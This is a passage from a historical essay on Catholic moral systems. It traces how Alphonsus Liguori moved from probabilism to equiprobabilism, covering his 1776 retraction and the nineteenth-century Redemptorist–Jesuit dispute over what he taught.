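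Elmendorf, in his Anglican manual *Elements of Moral Theology*, makes a similar distinction between uncertainty about a law and uncertainty about a fact, and holds that for a doubtful fact "the rule is precisely the opposite". His example is a person who doubts whether he has fulfilled an obligation, and Alphonsus would agree that the obligation may still bind him. But this division does not match Alphonsus's, because the mother who could not remember making a vow also doubted a fact, and in her case liberty had possession.

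### Sacraments and ends that must be secured

All three systems determine whether a person may act without sin. They do not help when she needs an act to have a particular effect, because she can have a clear conscience and still fail to produce it.

Theologians doubted whether baptism with rose-water was valid. A priest who has ordinary water may not use rose-water instead, even if good authors think it valid, because if they are mistaken the child remains unbaptised. If the child is dying and he has nothing else, he should use it, since a doubtful baptism is better than none. Harty's article on New Advent allows mere probability in one other situation, when the Church will certainly supply whatever the act lacks. The Church can do this for a confessor whose authority to absolve is in doubt, because that authority comes from the Church, but it cannot make a baptism valid if rose-water does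 not count as water.

The same reasoning covers any end that a person must secure. Harty's example is eternal salvation, for which nobody may rely on uncertain means. A tutiorist would conclude that people must always take the safe side, because sin endangers salvation and every doubtful law brings a risk of sin. The other systems avoid this conclusion by distinguishing material sin from formal sin, which a person commits knowingly. Only formal sin endangers salvation, and someone who acts with a certain conscience does not commit it. A reflex principle that gives her such a conscience is therefore a certain means of avoiding formal sin, even if she is wrong about the law.

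People may also disagree about which course is safe. Elmendorf discusses an argument that a Protestant who is not certain Rome has no claim on him should convert to Roman Catholicism because submission is safer. He replies that leaving one's religion without moral certainty that duty requires it is a sin, so the supposedly safe course endangers the convert's salvation. A Catholic would reject his premises, but the exchange shows that "choose the safe means" gives no guidance until people agree on what the danger is.

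### The rights of others and the doubtfully paid debt

A hunter sees something move in a thicket and thinks it is a deer, but cannot rule out a man. None of the three systems allows him to shoot on a probable opinion, because a man in the thicket would have a right not to be put at that risk. Likewise, a doctor may not use a remedy that is probably safe when he has one that is certainly safe, because the patient who engaged him has a right to the safer one. These cases differ from that of the woman who doubts whether she must fast, because she puts nobody else at risk.

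Debts involve both this limit and the possession rule. A tailor certainly owed a merchant 100 ducats and cannot remember whether he paid. Neither man has kept accounts, and the evidence is evenly balanced. If the tailor could use the possession rule as the schoolmaster did, he would have to pay all 100, because the debt was certain and only the payment is in doubt. If he could use probabilism, he would pay nothing.

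According to Harty's article on New Advent, the prevailing view required neither. Justice demands equality between the parties, so the tailor must pay at least *pro rata dubii*, in proportion to the doubt. Harty gives no figures, but on the natural reading the tailor pays 50 ducats if the evidence is balanced, and 25 if it favours his having paid by 75 to 25. If the doubt were about a vow, Alphonsus's rule would release him completely on the same evidence.

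Dividing the debt limits what either man can lose. If the tailor pays in full, he may lose 100 ducats that he did not owe, and if he pays nothing, the merchant may lose 100 that he was owed. If he pays half, one of them loses 50 whatever the truth is. This works because money can be divided, unlike most of the obligations that the moral systems were meant for, since keeping half a fast does not fulfil half the law.

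The ruling is still awkward for equiprobabilists. They took the possession rule from lawsuits over property, and Bartoccetti's judge would order a debtor who could not prove payment to pay in full. An equiprobabilist could use Harty's "at least" to argue that the tailor should also pay in full, as a matter of conscience. A defender of the prevailing view can reply that a judge applies the burden of proof because he must decide for one party, whereas the tailor is free to share the loss.

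The limit protects only established rights. If the tailor doubts whether he ever borrowed the money, the merchant has no established claim, and the tailor may keep what he has. If he doubts whether the merchant forgave the debt, the debt is certain and only its end is in doubt, so he seems to owe a share as before. Creditors may forgive debts, according to New Advent's article on the subject. A debtor is also excused for as long as he cannot pay without reducing himself and his family to beggary, so a tailor in that position does not owe even the share for now.

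## How Alphonsus moved from probabiliorism to equiprobabilism

Alphonsus was sixty-five when he announced equiprobabilism in 1762. His teachers had trained him as a probabiliorist, and he had defended probabilism in print since 1749. By 1762 several Catholic governments were turning against the Jesuits, the best-known defenders of probabilism, so he had a reason to distance himself from it whether or not he had changed his mind. The order of his publications and his letters to printers, lawyers and fellow Redemptorists help to distinguish his convictions from his caution.

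### Strict teachers and frightened penitents

Alphonsus became a priest in December 1726 and began hearing confessions about a year later. His teachers in Naples were rigorists, and his first moral textbook was by François Genet, a French probabiliorist. By his own later account, he keenly defended their system for a long time.

On the missions, Alphonsus saw how strict teaching affected penitents. In parts of Puglia, the bishops had made cursing the dead a reserved sin, which an ordinary confessor could not absolve without special permission. Capone (1981), in *S. Alfonso e Paolo Cafaro primi lettori di teologia nello studentato redentorista*, draws on the order's first historian, Antonio Tannoia, to report that Alphonsus examined what people meant by the curse and found that they were venting their anger at somebody living. They believed the curse was a mortal sin, but kept using it and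 stayed away from the sacraments for months. After consulting theologians in Naples and Rome, Alphonsus published a letter in 1746 arguing that the curse was not in itself a mortal sin. A friar from Puglia objected, asking who he was to come "out of the wood" and tell others what to do.

Alphonsus thought the strict opinion false, not merely doubtful, so the dispute did not depend on a moral system. But it is an early example of the harm from rigid teaching that he later described in the foreword to his moral theology.

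Two Redemptorist historians have looked for more personal reasons. Ferrero's *La mentalidad moral de San Alfonso en su cuaderno espiritual* (1973) studies a private notebook that Alphonsus kept from 1726 to 1743. Slightly more than half of its pages contain resolutions, oaths, orders from his spiritual directors and answers to his questions about conscience. Ferrero argues that Alphonsus's moral theology responded to his own scruples as well as his penitents'. The notebook makes that plausible and helps explain why Alphonsus cared so much about reaching certainty when in doubt. But it ends nineteen years before he announced equiprobabilism, so it cannot show why he changed his method of reaching it.

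Chiovaro (1997), in *S. Alfonso Maria de Liguori*, emphasises Alphonsus's years as a lawyer. Alphonsus entered the law faculty at twelve and practised until 1723, and Chiovaro thinks this taught him to look at a case from the side of the accused. Of the 885 authors in the index to the critical edition of the *Theologia moralis*, 205 are legal sources or writers on law, though Chiovaro concedes that a count of names does not measure influence. He also traces Alphonsus's two maxims, that a doubtful law does not bind and that liberty has possession, to his legal studies. Alphonsus would certainly have recognised them as legal maxims, but Sánchez and other theologians had applied the rule of possession to questions of conscience long before, so he could have taken it from their books.

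### The notes on Busenbaum and the defence of probabilism

From the end of 1744 Alphonsus taught moral theology to young Redemptorists at Deliceto, a remote house in Puglia. He published the first edition of his moral theology for them in 1748, as notes on Busenbaum. Many of the notes dealt with cases he had resolved during missions. Busenbaum taught probabilism, and in the notes Alphonsus often treated a lenient opinion as "probable" on the authority of the theologians who held it.

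Alphonsus defended the probabilist rule in a Latin dissertation of 1749, whose title describes it as the "moderate use" of a probable opinion "in competition with a more probable one". He defended it again in a dissertation of 1755.

In the preface to the second edition (1753), which Capone quotes, Alphonsus wrote that he had sent the 1748 book to press too hastily and that it had satisfied others but not himself. He had aimed to keep to "a middle way" between authors who were too rigid and authors who were too kind. He meant that his answers to particular questions should be neither harsh nor lax. He was not yet describing equiprobabilism, since he was still a probabilist.

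### Ninety-nine answers revised in the 1750s

The second edition came out in two volumes, in 1753 and 1755. Alphonsus compiled a list of ninety-nine questions that he had answered differently in the first edition, and it survives in the *Elenchus quaestionum*, the catalogue of his corrections. Most of the changes made his answers stricter:

- In 1748 he called it probable that a person could drink chocolate any number of times on a fast day. He now allowed one cup, because custom permitted it.
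- He had reported the opinion that a servant could accompany his master to a brothel simply because it was his job. He now required at least the threat of serious harm.
- If merchants had formed an unjust monopoly, he had reported an opinion that other sellers could charge the same price. He now preferred the view that they could not.
- He had thought it probable that a man could get drunk to escape someone who threatened to kill him otherwise. He now rejected this.

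A few of Alphonsus's answers became milder. He had denied that anyone could buy a thing at the lowest price from a seller who didn't know its worth, but he now defended the practice. He had also denied that a man who wrongfully forced another to gamble could keep his winnings, but he now thought it more probable that the man could, provided he was not the more skilful player.

In most entries he stops relying on authors whose opinion he had earlier called probable or at least reported without rejecting. A probabilist can do this without changing his system, because he follows only solidly probable opinions and may decide that fewer of them are solid than he had thought. The list therefore shows that Alphonsus had begun to give stricter answers before the worst attacks on the Jesuits, while he was still defending their system in print, but it does not show that he was leaving probabilism.

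One entry anticipates the later rule. In 1748 Alphonsus sided with authors who held that a bishop did not sin mortally by giving a minor church post without the care of souls to the less worthy candidate. In the second edition he thought the opposite more probable. The editors add that in 1759, in the *Homo apostolicus*, he wrote that the lenient view was not improbable but that the opposite was "certainly more probable". A probabilist would let the bishop follow the lenient view because it was not improbable. Under the rule Alphonsus adopted three years later, the stricter view would prevail if it was both certainly and notably more probable.

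### The dissertation of 1762

Alphonsus published his new rule in a short Italian dissertation. He now held that a person may follow the less safe opinion when it is as probable as the safe one, but not when the safe one is "notably and certainly" more probable. Under this rule, the painter whose arguments weigh 75 to 25 for the law had to stop work, though Alphonsus would have let him continue in 1755.

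Portugal had expelled the Jesuits in 1759, and the courts of Toulouse and Paris had condemned Busenbaum's handbook, mainly for what it taught about killing rulers. Hostility to Jesuit moral theology came from moral conviction as well as political fear. Weiss (2015), in *Vom Jansenismus zum Liguorismus in der Beichtpastoral (1700-1850)*, treats Jansenism, the severe reform movement that led much of the opposition, as a genuine attempt to renew Catholic morality. When Alphonsus gave up the most criticised part of probabilism in 1762, he could have been responding to the political danger, the moral criticism or both.

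His letters to his Venetian publisher, Giambattista Remondini, show how much he worried about appearances. On 12 June 1763 he wrote that Busenbaum's name had become hateful almost everywhere, and that people reacted with horror, "as if one had named Luther". His companions wanted him to remove Busenbaum's text and make the whole work his own. In August he replied that rewriting everything was impossible, because he was old and ill and none of the others could do it to his liking. He rewrote only some parts, beginning with the treatise on conscience.

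Removing Busenbaum's name would have protected Alphonsus without changing his teaching. The new rule offered much less protection, because strict writers objected chiefly to the freedom it still allowed in equal doubts. If caution had been his main motive, he would have done better to return to the system he had learned as a student.

### Patuzzi's attack and Alphonsus's replies

Patuzzi answered the dissertation in 1764 with *La causa del probabilismo*, published under the name Adelfo Dositeo. In its full title he promised to convict probabilism of falsehood once again, treating Alphonsus's new rule as the old one. Alphonsus replied with an *Apologia* in the same year. In 1765 Patuzzi published two volumes of theological observations on the *Apologia*, and Alphonsus responded with a fuller treatise, *Dell'uso moderato dell'opinione probabile*.

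The treatise has almost the same title as his probabilist dissertations, but he had dropped the words about competition with a more probable opinion. The "moderate use" he now defended was the use of an opinion about as probable as its opposite. He and Patuzzi agreed that a notably more probable law binds. They disagreed about evenly balanced doubts, including whether the eternal law gives law possession before any human being exists, and neither gave way.

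Alphonsus's quarrel with the Dominican Patuzzi was not simply one between rival orders, because Alphonsus had close ties with Patuzzi's order. The Dominican Ludovico Fiorillo had advised him during the founding of the Redemptorists, and *Sant'Alfonso e i domenicani* (Miele, 2011) includes the collaboration of Dominicans in his diocese among those ties.

In 1769, the year Patuzzi died, Alphonsus published another *Apologia* on the subject. In its title he complained that some people called his theology lax, as though he followed the probabilists and "especially the less probable opinion". His complaint was reasonable, since seven years earlier he had publicly rejected following the less probable opinion when it is notably less probable.

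### The sixth edition and a second list of corrections

Alphonsus put the new rule into the *Theologia moralis* itself in the sixth edition of 1767. He also printed a second list of corrections, drawn up in 1765 and covering twenty-three questions. He added three more in the eighth edition of 1779, the last in his lifetime.

The 1765 list begins with a doubt about whether an obligation has ended. A man judges that he has probably fulfilled a vow, said his required prayers or performed a penance, but it is still probable that he has not. Alphonsus had earlier reported several authors who said the man need not do it again. He now held that he must, because "the obligation already contracted is in possession" until he has certainly met it.

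In the same list, Alphonsus also corrected a ruling on confession. He had held that a penitent who had certainly committed a mortal sin need not confess it if he believed that he had probably confessed it already. Alphonsus now required the penitent to confess it, because the duty to confess was certain and so the confession had to be certain too. When he repeated these two rulings in 1779, he cited Concina, a leading opponent of probabilism, against theologians such as Suárez and the Jesuit de Lugo.

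These entries show that by 1765 Alphonsus was using possession against liberty as well as for it. But Alphonsus here requires certain evidence of release, while Connell requires only a notably greater probability. They agree only if a notably greater probability counts as certainty in the broad sense.

The list shows that he had become stricter on some questions and more lenient on others. He had earlier held that a thief who intends to steal a hundred gold coins, and takes them one at a time on separate occasions, probably commits a single sin. He now held that the thief commits a hundred mortal sins. But he also decided that an excommunicated priest could absolve a dying person if no other priest was available, which he had previously denied, and he came to think it fairly probable that celebrating Mass without a cross is not a mortal sin.

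On one question he changed his mind twice. In 1748 he thought it more probable that clergy who spent the surplus income from their posts on worldly things did not have to make restitution. In the second edition he preferred the opposite view. In the 1765 list he judged the milder opinion no less probable in practice, because of the authority and reasoning of Aquinas. The editors remark that he was not ashamed to correct himself again. This second change is good evidence that he kept weighing the arguments, since a man trying only to satisfy strict critics would have had no reason to make it.

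### Accusations in Sicily

The Kingdom of Naples expelled the Jesuits in November 1767, and officials began to ask whether the Redemptorists were carrying on Jesuit teaching. The first serious trouble came in Sicily, where Pietro Paolo Blasucci led the Redemptorist mission. Alphonsus had taught Blasucci, but the two disagreed about how much more probable a strict opinion must be before a person has to follow it.

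Blasucci thought that an advantage of one or two degrees of probability was enough. Alphonsus told him in November 1768 that this was confused and scrupulous, because nobody has a *mezza canna*, a measuring rod, that can detect such a difference. Yet Alphonsus himself wrote in a letter that one degree of greater probability suffices. Aertnys took that degree to be a substantial one, and Alphonsus's reply to Blasucci makes that reading more likely.

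Blasucci soon concluded that the order had to separate its cause from its founder's. On 22 March 1769 he assured Diodato Targianni, a councillor on the Palermo committee that dealt with Jesuit affairs, that Redemptorists would be ashamed to profess the Jesuits' probable system. He enclosed the title page of a moral manual he proposed to write in place of Alphonsus's.

Twelve days later he wrote more frankly to Father Villani, who governed the order on Alphonsus's behalf. In his opinion, the equiprobable system "in truth comes down to the defence of the pure probable". He did not doubt Alphonsus's sincerity, and thought it would do the old bishop no harm to die with probabilist ideas. But he feared that the order would be ruined by its reputation for Jesuit laxity, which he said most people saw as the plague of the world.

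This is valuable testimony from a pupil who admired Alphonsus, though Blasucci was also trying to save his mission. His judgement fits balanced doubts about whether a law exists, but it leaves out the other cases, in which Alphonsus had answered differently from the probabilists for several years. Chiovaro notes that Blasucci had not yet read the new *Apologia* when he dismissed it as a repetition of old arguments against Patuzzi.

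The Redemptorists left Sicily in the summer of 1773, the year in which the pope suppressed the Jesuits everywhere, though they later returned.

### The retraction of 1776

In Naples the danger grew out of a lawsuit over property. Two local opponents, Sarnelli and Maffei, had spent about ten years trying to have the Redemptorists dissolved, arguing that their houses lacked proper royal authorisation. In October 1775 the king's chief minister, Bernardo Tanucci, asked the crown prosecutor Fernando de León to examine their charges. De León centred the case on Alphonsus's moral theology, which he argued continued that of the Jesuits. In January 1776 the case went to the Giunta degli Abusi, the committee that had ordered the Jesuits' suppression in the kingdom.

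On 23 January Alphonsus wrote to Angelo Maione, who was handling the affair in Naples, that their only hope was God, "who is more powerful than Tanucci". He asked the order's lawyer to publicise his retraction. He said that he had held some lenient doctrines when young, had withdrawn them many years before and had declared himself a probabiliorist. He insisted that he had done so out of conscience and not because of the case. He reported that when another lawyer told Tanucci about the retraction, the minister answered, "So they made him retract."

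Alphonsus may have been referring to a printed sheet that somebody later pasted into a copy of the *Theologia moralis* at Pagani. On the sheet he declares that he "absolutely" rejects probabilism, and that a person must follow the opinion for the law when it is more probable. He admits that he once followed the lenient view, says he would think himself damned if he were now speaking from self-interest, and adds that his companions agree with him.

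The sheet is unsigned. A former owner of the book wrote the date 1778 on it, but Chiovaro argues that this date is wrong. In May 1776 Alphonsus sent Vincenzo Di Maio, a professor at Naples, a "small manifesto" of his system, and in July he called it a little card, which fits a single sheet much better than a book. After 1776 he had much less need for such a declaration. Chiovaro therefore tentatively dates the sheet to the end of 1775 or January 1776. A companion may have drafted it, but Alphonsus's letters show that he approved of its contents.

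### Whether he was a probabiliorist

Chiovaro asks whether Alphonsus can really have meant this. By the usual definition he was not a probabiliorist in 1776, since he still let people follow an equally probable opinion for liberty. Chiovaro also finds it odd, perhaps even equivocal, that Alphonsus cited his published works as proof.

Alphonsus did not adopt this label just for the lawsuit. In a letter of 28 March 1767, eight months before the Jesuits' expulsion from Naples, he wrote that he was already "a probabiliorist; a tutiorist, no". He explained that he forbade people to follow the less probable opinion when the opinion for the law was certainly more probable. In his view, anyone who also required the safer opinion when two were equally probable was a tutiorist. By this definition, Patuzzi was a tutiorist and Alphonsus was the true probabiliorist.

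Alphonsus gave a fuller explanation in a letter to Blasucci of 5 August 1772. He told Blasucci to keep saying that they were all probabiliorists, "and this is the truth", because nobody may follow an opinion merely because it is probable. When opinions were equally probable, he argued, only the doubt had been promulgated, not the law. He complained that Targianni talked about these terms without understanding them.

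The letter shows that Alphonsus left part of his argument out of the printed sheet. In the sheet, he writes that a person cannot follow an equally probable opinion, because its probability alone does not give moral certainty. He believed this, but omitted the second step, in which a reflex principle supplies the certainty. A royal official who read the sheet would conclude that a painter with balanced arguments had to stop painting, though Alphonsus thought she could continue. He also wrote "more probable" without requiring that the difference be notable.

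Chiovaro thinks that Alphonsus, under pressure from his companions, persuaded himself that the issue was only one of words. If people would no longer tolerate the name "probabilism", he could accept the other name as long as nobody changed the content of his teaching. Chiovaro sees in this the habits of an advocate saving what he could, in this case the order and substance of his moral theology. That explanation fits the letters better than either a real conversion or a plain lie. The phrase about damnation is still hard to excuse, because it encourages readers to trust a statement that most of them would misunderstand.

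Later events support the view that Alphonsus changed the name of his system under pressure but not its content. In July 1776 he was planning a new, shorter moral manual that would agree with the printed sheet, and had called Blasucci from Sicily to write it. Tanucci fell from power in October, and after the end of that year the correspondence mentions neither the manual nor the retraction. De León continued his attack with a report in February 1777. Alphonsus, now eighty, answered with a long memorial to the king in which he denied following Jesuit doctrine and explained his system, but did not call himself a probabiliorist.

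He did not do so in the 1779 edition either, though he moderated some of his positions. He kept his warning that, given human frailty, the narrower way is not always safer for souls.

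## The Redemptorist–Jesuit dispute over what Alphonsus taught

Alphonsus died in 1787, and over the next century Rome gave his works an authority that few other moralists have had. Probabilists and equiprobabilists both wanted him on their side. Redemptorists taught that he had rejected probabilism and built a system of his own. Several Jesuits, whose order Pius VII had restored in 1814, replied that he had remained a probabilist and changed only his wording.

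### What Rome approved between 1803 and 1871

The first approval of Alphonsus's works was only a finding that nothing in them deserved censure. Before a beatification, the Congregation of Rites, a department of the papal government, had examiners read everything the candidate had written. Pius VII approved its finding on Alphonsus's printed and manuscript works on 18 May 1803, and confirmed a second decree in September, after more writings had turned up.

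Guerber's *Le rôle de Pio Brunone Lanteri dans l'introduction de la morale liguorienne* describes how French readers argued over what this finding meant. In 1823 the anonymous *Réflexions* argued that nobody may accuse an opinion of error once the Church has found nothing in it against faith or morals. It also relied on a decree of 1807, in which the pope recognised Alphonsus's heroic virtue, including prudence. The official who argued against the cause had objected to Alphonsus's views on probabilism, but the judges had still found in Alphonsus's favour. According to the *Réflexions*, a man who taught dangerous principles all his life, and defended them against public attack, could not have been prudent. That is a fair answer to anyone who called the system dangerous, but it does not prove the system correct, since a prudent man can defend a mistaken theory.

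In 1817 Calogero Giaccone, a Redemptorist novice in Sicily, printed a supposed proclamation of Pius VII that no priest could become a confessor without knowing Alphonsus's moral theology. A Naples printer repeated it in his edition of the *Theologia moralis*. The Holy See denied the proclamation. The Redemptorist historian Giuseppe Orlandi (1997) points out in *Il «caso Panzuti»* that a cardinal had supposedly announced the rule at an examination of confessors on Friday 24 January 1817, but the three examinations that month all took place on Tuesdays. In 1823 Gaetano De Fulgore, a canon at Aversa, denied that Rome had ever declared Alphonsus's moral teaching safe and to be followed. Citing Benedict XIV, he also held that people may still criticise a canonised saint's opinions with moderation and good reasons.

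Rome soon went further than De Fulgore had allowed. Thomas Gousset, a seminary professor at Besançon and later a cardinal, prompted two questions to the Sacred Penitentiary, the Roman tribunal for matters of conscience, which replied on 5 July 1831. It said that a professor of theology could safely hold and teach the opinions in Alphonsus's moral theology, but that nobody should blame those who followed other approved authors. If a confessor followed all of Alphonsus's opinions solely because Rome had found nothing in them to censure, nobody should trouble him. The reply made Alphonsus's answers to particular questions safe to use but did not reject the rival moral systems.

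In the bull of canonisation of 26 May 1839, Gregory XVI praised the unusual force, abundance and variety of Alphonsus's teaching, but in terms too general to support either the Redemptorist or the Jesuit interpretation of it.

The doctorate of 1871, which the Redemptorists had sought partly to settle the dispute, came closest to doing so. Their general, Nicolas Mauron, began the campaign in 1866. According to Orlandi's *La causa per il dottorato di S. Alfonso*, one motive was to have Rome examine Alphonsus's system again and so silence those who denied its originality. Mauron collected signatures from 728 of about 961 cardinals, patriarchs, archbishops and bishops, and the Jesuit general also sent his support. The cardinals consulted two theologians, whose names stayed secret. One was wholly in favour. The other doubted that Alphonsus's moral works would last, and compared them to the manual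 of the Jesuit Antoine, once immensely successful but by then almost forgotten. When the cardinals voted on 11 March 1871, Cardinal Barnabò thought the time wrong because critics were still attacking Alphonsus's moral teaching, but the vote was unanimous, with one possible exception.

Pius IX confirmed the result on 23 March. The decree, which Aertnys reprints, credits Alphonsus with laying "a safe way" between the lax and the rigid opinions of theologians. In an apostolic letter of 7 July, the pope repeated this and ordered Catholics to cite and use all of Alphonsus's works in Church studies. The decree does not name a moral system, and a moderate probabilist could accept all of it, since he too claimed to hold a position between laxity and rigour.

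Probabilists nevertheless built an argument on the four approvals. According to Harty's article on New Advent, they said that the Church could not approve a system that lets people do what is forbidden, and that the approved works include Alphonsus's treatises in favour of probabilism. Equiprobabilists answered that the approved works also include his treatises in favour of equiprobabilism, which, if false, would harm people too by imposing burdens that nobody ought to bear. The reply seems decisive, because Alphonsus allows people to follow a less probable opinion in some of these books but in others forbids it when the difference in probability is notable. Rome cannot have judged both rules true, so it can only have judged that a Catholic may hold either.

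### Ballerini's case for a probabilist Alphonsus

Seminaries in the mid-nineteenth century widely used a clear textbook by Jean-Pierre Gury, a French Jesuit. Mauron complained that Gury had followed Alphonsus almost completely until 1854 and then moved away from him, especially over probabilism. Antonio Ballerini, who taught moral theology at the Jesuits' Collegio Romano, went further, arguing in his lecture opening the academic year 1863–64 that Alphonsus had always favoured probabilism and had not invented a new system. He published the lecture in 1864 with a dedication to the Redemptorists, and in 1866 published Gury's textbook with notes that widened the differences.

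The Redemptorists chose Rudolf von Smetana, an elderly Austrian living in Bavaria, to reply. His letters of 1868 appear in *Appendice II* (1971), a collection of documents on the doctorate. Smetana was hostile to his opponents and called their mistakes deceptions, but he reported their arguments in some detail. According to Smetana, Ballerini thought that Alphonsus had lacked the courage to call himself a probabilist in public, and had defended equiprobabilism only for show, quieting his critics with a proposition that no reasonable person had ever doubted. Ballerini also claimed that editors at Bassano had falsified the treatise on conscience in a printing of the *Theologia moralis*. Another Jesuit, Montrouzier, argued that nobody with any sense of logic could accept that a doubtful law does not bind and still seriously defend equiprobabilism.

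Smetana answered that Alphonsus had often called the choice of a system a grave matter of conscience, so defending one he thought false would have meant betraying the truth out of fear of other people. Smetana also collected quotations to show that Alphonsus had taught the same principles from 1762 until his death, and that nobody had tampered with his text.

The quotations are better evidence than the appeal to Alphonsus's character, and they also rebut the charge of forgery. That charge was already weak, because Alphonsus himself rewrote the treatise on conscience in the 1760s, which can explain the differences between editions.

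Smetana also wrote that if anything could stop the doctorate, it was the belief that Alphonsus had held a probabilism on the edge of condemnation. The official arguing against the doctorate used Ballerini's notes, so the Redemptorists answered them in the papers for the cause, in a supplement of 538 pages. Their lawyer, Ilario Alibrandi, disliked the idea because he had taken on the cause of a saint and did not want people to think he had written an attack on a famous professor.

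### The Vindiciae Alphonsianae and its author

In 1873 the Redemptorists published a fuller reply in Rome, a Latin book of 960 pages called *Vindiciae Alphonsianae*, or "Defence of Alphonsus". According to Orlandi's study of the doctorate, Smetana supplied most of the material, but he had died in September 1871, so others must have prepared the book for the press.

Library catalogues can mislead readers about who wrote *Vindiciae Alphonsianae*. The Online Books Page's *Books by Antonio Ballerini* includes the 1873 edition and the second edition of 1874, although the full title describes a defence of Alphonsus's moral teaching against Ballerini's attacks. Another library record lists the book under Alphonsus, who died eighty-six years before the 1873 edition appeared.

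The Redemptorists printed 2,970 copies of the first edition and had about 400 left after two months. In the same year Victor De Buck, a Belgian Jesuit, replied with *Vindiciae Ballerinianae*, in which he reprinted Ballerini's lecture. The Redemptorists answered him in their second edition, and Ballerini answered them in his 1874 edition of Gury. A Dutch Jesuit defended Ballerini so calmly that he persuaded some Dutch Redemptorists. This surprised Mauron, who thought that every Redemptorist had a duty to hold and follow the founder's doctrines.

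Both orders had interests beyond the history of an idea. Mauron believed that the Jesuits wanted to claim Alphonsus's merit for their own authors, on whom he had drawn heavily. Orlandi, who worked from the Redemptorists' own archives, concedes that the Redemptorists also wanted to prove that their congregation could produce serious scholarship. The quarrel involved few people, and Redemptorist houses of study went on using Gury's textbook after 1871. In 1874 a papal secretary wrote to Salvatore Vittozzi, a Neapolitan priest who had criticised Ballerini. The Redemptorists took the letter as implied approval of their position and as a chance to leave a controversy that had become unproductive.

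### New manuals and newly found letters

The Redemptorists still needed a textbook of their own. Anthony Konings published one in Boston in 1874, but a French Jesuit review mocked it as Gury and Ballerini with a recommendation from a disciple of Alphonsus. Clément Marc began a more ambitious manual in Rome in 1872. Mauron expected merciless criticism, so he sent each part to experts in the order's provinces, and Marc did not finish until 1885.

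Aertnys followed in 1886, praising the recent manuals of both Marc and the German Jesuit Augustin Lehmkuhl, a sign that tempers had cooled. But he claimed that Alphonsus had as much authority in moral theology as Aquinas has in doctrine, partly because, he said, Alphonsus had received a heavenly light from God. A probabilist could accept all this, since it did not settle which of Alphonsus's books to follow.

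The controversy also led researchers to about a hundred unpublished letters by Alphonsus. Orlandi thinks they confirm the Redemptorists' account of his system. The order included them in a three-volume edition of his correspondence, published from 1887 to 1890. But one of the editors, Pitocchi, persuaded Mauron to leave out passages that might revive the quarrel.

### Whether Alphonsus changed his mind

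Ballerini and his critics often failed to separate the question of whether Alphonsus gave up a view he had held from the question of whether equiprobabilism differs from probabilism. The answer to the second depends only on the two rules, not on his life. He could have sincerely changed his mind and adopted a rule that differs very little from the old one.

The Jesuits gave two answers to the first question. According to Smetana, Ballerini held that Alphonsus pretended. Harty's article on New Advent reports a milder answer, which involves no deception. On this account, Alphonsus changed how he expressed his view in order to exclude laxism and to indicate when an opinion is solidly probable.

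The best evidence for the milder account is the reason Alphonsus gives for his new rule. He still lets people follow a solidly probable opinion, but denies that an opinion is solidly probable when the opposite one is certainly and notably more probable. A moderate probabilist can accept this as a stricter test of solid probability. The lists of corrections also support the milder account. Alphonsus changed ninety-nine answers in the 1750s, while still defending probabilism, but listed only twenty-three changes in 1765, after announcing the new system. One might expect more changes if the new rule were very different.

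The strongest evidence on the other side is that Alphonsus later forbade something he had permitted. In the titles of his 1749 and 1755 dissertations he defended following a probable opinion against a more probable one, but in 1762 he forbade this when the difference in probability is notable and certain. Harty adds that towards the end of his life Alphonsus often declared that he was not a probabilist. Those declarations are weaker evidence than they seem, since he sometimes chose his labels under political pressure, and called himself a probabiliorist during the lawsuit of the 1770s.

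The corrections of 1765 are harder for the Jesuits to explain. Alphonsus ruled that a man who has only probably fulfilled a vow is still bound by it, because the obligation is in possession. The vow binds him even if his reasons for thinking he has fulfilled it are as good as the reasons against, so the ruling does not depend on any weakness in the opinion for liberty. A stricter test of solid probability cannot produce that result, since two equally strong opinions would both pass or both fail. Alphonsus therefore changed his rule as well as his wording for doubts about whether an obligation has ended. The milder Jesuit account remains possible for doubts about whether a law exists, though his own titles count against it.

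### Whether the two systems differ in logic

Ballerini's remark about a proposition that nobody doubted bears on the second question. Everyone agrees that a law binds a person who is morally certain of it. If "notably and certainly more probable" means morally certain in the broad sense, as Aertnys held, then a probabilist can accept Alphonsus's rule without giving anything up. But most probabilists thought an opinion could be solidly probable even when the opposite one was clearly stronger, and anyone who holds that view has to reject the rule. The easiest way for Ballerini to read Alphonsus as a probabilist is therefore to concede the cases that probabilists and their critics had disputed since the seventeenth century.

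Montrouzier's charge of bad logic depends on what counts as a doubtful law. If any solidly probable objection makes a law doubtful, equiprobabilists contradict themselves. They avoid this by calling a law doubtful only when the reasons on each side are equal or nearly so. Montrouzier needed to show that his own definition was right, which the maxim alone does not do.

A French theologian, Abbé Martinet, criticised Alphonsus while defending equiprobabilism. He wanted to base the system only on the maxim that a doubtful law does not bind. In a letter in *Appendice II*, Smetana quotes him as calling the possession rule useless for establishing equiprobabilism, and even contrary to it. Smetana replied that without the rule nobody could defend the system against both probabilists and probabiliorists.

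Smetana was right about doubts over whether a law has ended, because without possession, Martinet's maxim frees a person whenever the arguments are balanced, as probabilism does. Martinet had a better case on doubts about whether a law exists, since the argument from promulgation already supports Alphonsus's ruling there.

### Lehmkuhl, Wouters and the decree of 1680

In the early twentieth century the argument shifted from what Alphonsus had taught to the merits of the systems themselves. Lehmkuhl defended probabilism in *Probabilismus vindicatus* (1906) and again in the 1910 edition of his manual. Two Redemptorists, Ter Haar and Wouters, opposed him. Wouters argued from the duty to act in line with what is objectively right.

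They also had a new document to argue about after 19 April 1902, when the Secretary of the Holy Office published the authentic text of the decree that Innocent XI's officials had issued on 26 June 1680 about Thyrsus González. Harty's article on New Advent prints the decree in full. González had written a book against probabilism between 1670 and 1672, but in 1673 the Jesuit general, Oliva, refused to let him publish it. González then wrote to the pope.

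The Holy Office gave two orders. First, the Secretary of State was to have the papal nuncio in Spain tell González that Innocent had read his letter with approval. González was to defend the more probable opinion "freely and fearlessly" and attack the view that a person may follow a less probable opinion against one that he knows and judges to be more probable. Whatever he wrote for the more probable opinion would please the pope. Second, Oliva was to allow all Jesuits to write in the same way and to inform every Jesuit university.

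The decree's full text favours the probabilists' reading, that Innocent ordered only freedom to oppose their system, over the equiprobabilists' reading, that he judged against probabilism. Innocent had condemned laxist propositions outright the year before, so he could have forbidden probabilism in the same way. Instead he told Oliva to permit attacks on it, and did not tell him to stop Jesuits from defending it. But he was not neutral, since he commanded González to attack probabilism and promised to be pleased with the result.

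Equiprobabilists also had reason to be careful with the decree. It does not mention a notable difference in probability, so anyone who treats it as binding teaching could use it against Alphonsus's permission to follow a slightly less probable opinion. Ter Haar and Wouters could answer that people cannot really know so small a difference. That answer reconciles the decree with Alphonsus, but it comes from his theory, not from the text.

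González became general of the Jesuits in 1687 but did not publish his book until 1694. The freedom that Innocent had ordered was evidently limited in practice.

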